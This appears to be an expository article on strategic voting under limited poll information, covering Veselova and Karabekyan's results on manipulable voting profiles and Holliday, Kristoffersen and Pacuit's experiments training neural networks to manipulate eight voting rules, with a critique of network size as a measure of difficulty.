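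With full information such clashes are uncommon. For three candidates and 20 voters, allowing for the other manipulators lowers the share of manipulable profiles by 0.01 for plurality, 0.04 for veto and less than 0.005 for Borda. The effect is far greater when voters know little. If they know only the final winner, a calculation that ignores the other manipulators gives a share close to 1 for ten of the twelve rules studied, once there are more than six voters. When the calculation allows for them, the share eventually falls to exactly zero for all twelve rules except Copeland's method. Veselova and Karabekyan proved that the share falls to zero for every rule with fixed points and any number of candidates.

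These are the shares for 20 voters when everyone allows for the others' reactions:

| What the poll reveals | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the candidates | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Winners before tie-breaking | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Final winner only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the order of the candidates helps plurality voters coordinate. If A leads B and B leads C, C's supporters know to switch and B's supporters know not to, so their insincere votes no longer conflict. Instant-runoff voting doesn't have this problem in the second kind of poll, where its share is zero with 13 or more voters.

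Plurality's 0.38 depends heavily on alphabetical tie-breaking. If A is the sole leader, one switch can at best create a tie, which A wins. If C is the sole leader, supporters of A and B are tempted to switch to each other's candidates, and their lies conflict. If B is the sole leader, only the voters who rank C A B have a reason to switch, since a tie between A and B elects A. Profiles with B as sole leader make up about 27% of all profiles, and certain ties account for the rest of the 0.38. A random tie-break would give a different figure.

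The zeros in the bottom row also depend on the assumption that voters won't lie if the lie would hurt them in a single profile, however unlikely, even if it would help them in hundreds of others. A voter who maximises expected gain would often take that risk. Veselova and Karabekyan ask whether their voters are too cautious, and suggest calculating each voter's chances of success and failure.

### Training neural networks to manipulate

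Calculating the best ballot from a poll can be difficult because a great many profiles may fit the same poll. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) instead trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to choose a ballot by learning from examples. They trained each network for a particular rule, type of information and size of election. They used small elections, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, because a single voter hardly ever affects the result of a large one.

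Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each head-to-head contest
- the margin of each head-to-head contest
- the order of those margins from smallest to largest, without their sizes
- the winner or winners if everyone votes sincerely

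It then chose one of the possible rankings to submit, including the sincere one. The profit was

(utility from the submitted ballot − utility from the sincere ballot) / (utility of the best candidate − utility of the worst)

averaged over thousands of random elections. If a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a lie that elects the second instead of the last earns 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A lie that backfires counts as a negative profit. Ties count as lotteries with equal chances.

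The eight rules were Borda, plurality, instant-runoff voting, Black's rule, Nanson's method, minimax (also called maximin) and two recent rules, *Split Cycle* and *Stable Voting*. Split Cycle cancels the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects the candidates left undefeated. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners by looking at who would still win if a rival they clearly beat had not stood.

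Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. In elections where voters' utilities were drawn at random, the larger networks profited under all eight rules when they knew only who won each head-to-head contest, though by very different amounts. Knowing the exact margins added little except under Borda and Black's rule, which shares Borda's weakness because it falls back on Borda scores. First-place counts, which ordinary polls report, were much less useful. With six candidates, they allowed a profit under plurality but little or nothing under Borda.

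Limited information reduced a manipulator's gain most under instant-runoff voting. A manipulator who knew every ballot could gain more under it than under several other rules, but networks with limited information gained little. Networks that knew only the sincere winner gained 30–40% as much as a fully informed manipulator. With the same information, the average gain under minimax and Split Cycle was negative or barely positive. These two were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall.

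Networks also gained less from manipulating Stable Voting than from manipulating Borda, and they had to be larger to gain anything. Their success depended heavily on whether the number of voters was odd or even. With six candidates, networks could hardly manipulate Stable Voting with 11 voters but did better with 10. An even number allows exact ties in head-to-head contests, and Stable Voting resolves more of the resulting deadlocks than minimax does, so a single ballot has more influence.

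Profits also depended on the type of electorate. They were highest with random utilities and lower under a Mallows model, in which voters' rankings cluster around a common one. They were lowest when voters and candidates had random positions on a plane and voters preferred closer candidates. In that case, even the best networks made no profit under minimax, Nanson's method or Split Cycle. Because profits vary with the electorate, their size is less informative than the order of the rules.

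Manipulation was more profitable for a fully informed voter when there were more candidates. The profit from the networks' manipulation also rose at first, often up to four or five candidates, but it fell as a share of the fully informed voter's profit as the number of candidates rose from three to six.

### Is network size a good measure of difficulty?

Holliday and colleagues treat the size of the smallest neural network that can learn to manipulate a voting rule as a sign of how hard the rule is to manipulate. This measure has an advantage over NP-hardness, which concerns the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. Nanson's method, for example, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to gain from manipulating it in elections with at most six candidates. Their measure also reflects typical elections and the information voters realistically have. They cite research suggesting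 that what is easy for networks to learn may also be easy for people, and they note that a voter could use a network to decide how to vote.

The measure has several weaknesses. A small network's success proves that a simple strategy exists, but a failure may only mean that the network needed better training. The result can also depend on the type of network. Holliday and colleagues deliberately used a basic design with no built-in assumptions about the structure of the data, and they leave open how other designs would perform. A network for six candidates must also choose among 720 rankings, whereas a person might consider only two or three obvious lies, such as moving the strongest rival to last place.

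Training also rewarded the networks for choosing a best ballot as often as possible, regardless of how much they stood to gain or lose. Suppose 100 equally likely profiles fit a poll. A lie gains 0.1 in ten of them, loses 0.5 in five and changes nothing in the other 85. The lie is a best ballot in 95 profiles and the sincere ballot in only 90, so the training favours the lie, even though it loses 0.015 on average. This may be one reason why some networks ended up with negative profits, when always voting sincerely would have given them a profit of zero. Holliday and colleagues got much the same results with another way of labelling good ballots, which also gave credit to any profitable lie but still ignored the size of gains and losses.

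The gap between the networks and the fully informed manipulator is also difficult to interpret. A network may fall short because the strategy is hard to learn, or because the poll doesn't contain enough information for anyone to do better. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare each network with the best possible strategy for the same poll. This is feasible if, for example, voters know only how the candidates rank by first-place votes. A computer can generate random profiles, keep those with the right ranking, and average the results of each ballot the voter could cast. This is much harder for a poll that reports exact head-to-head margins, because few random profiles will match them.
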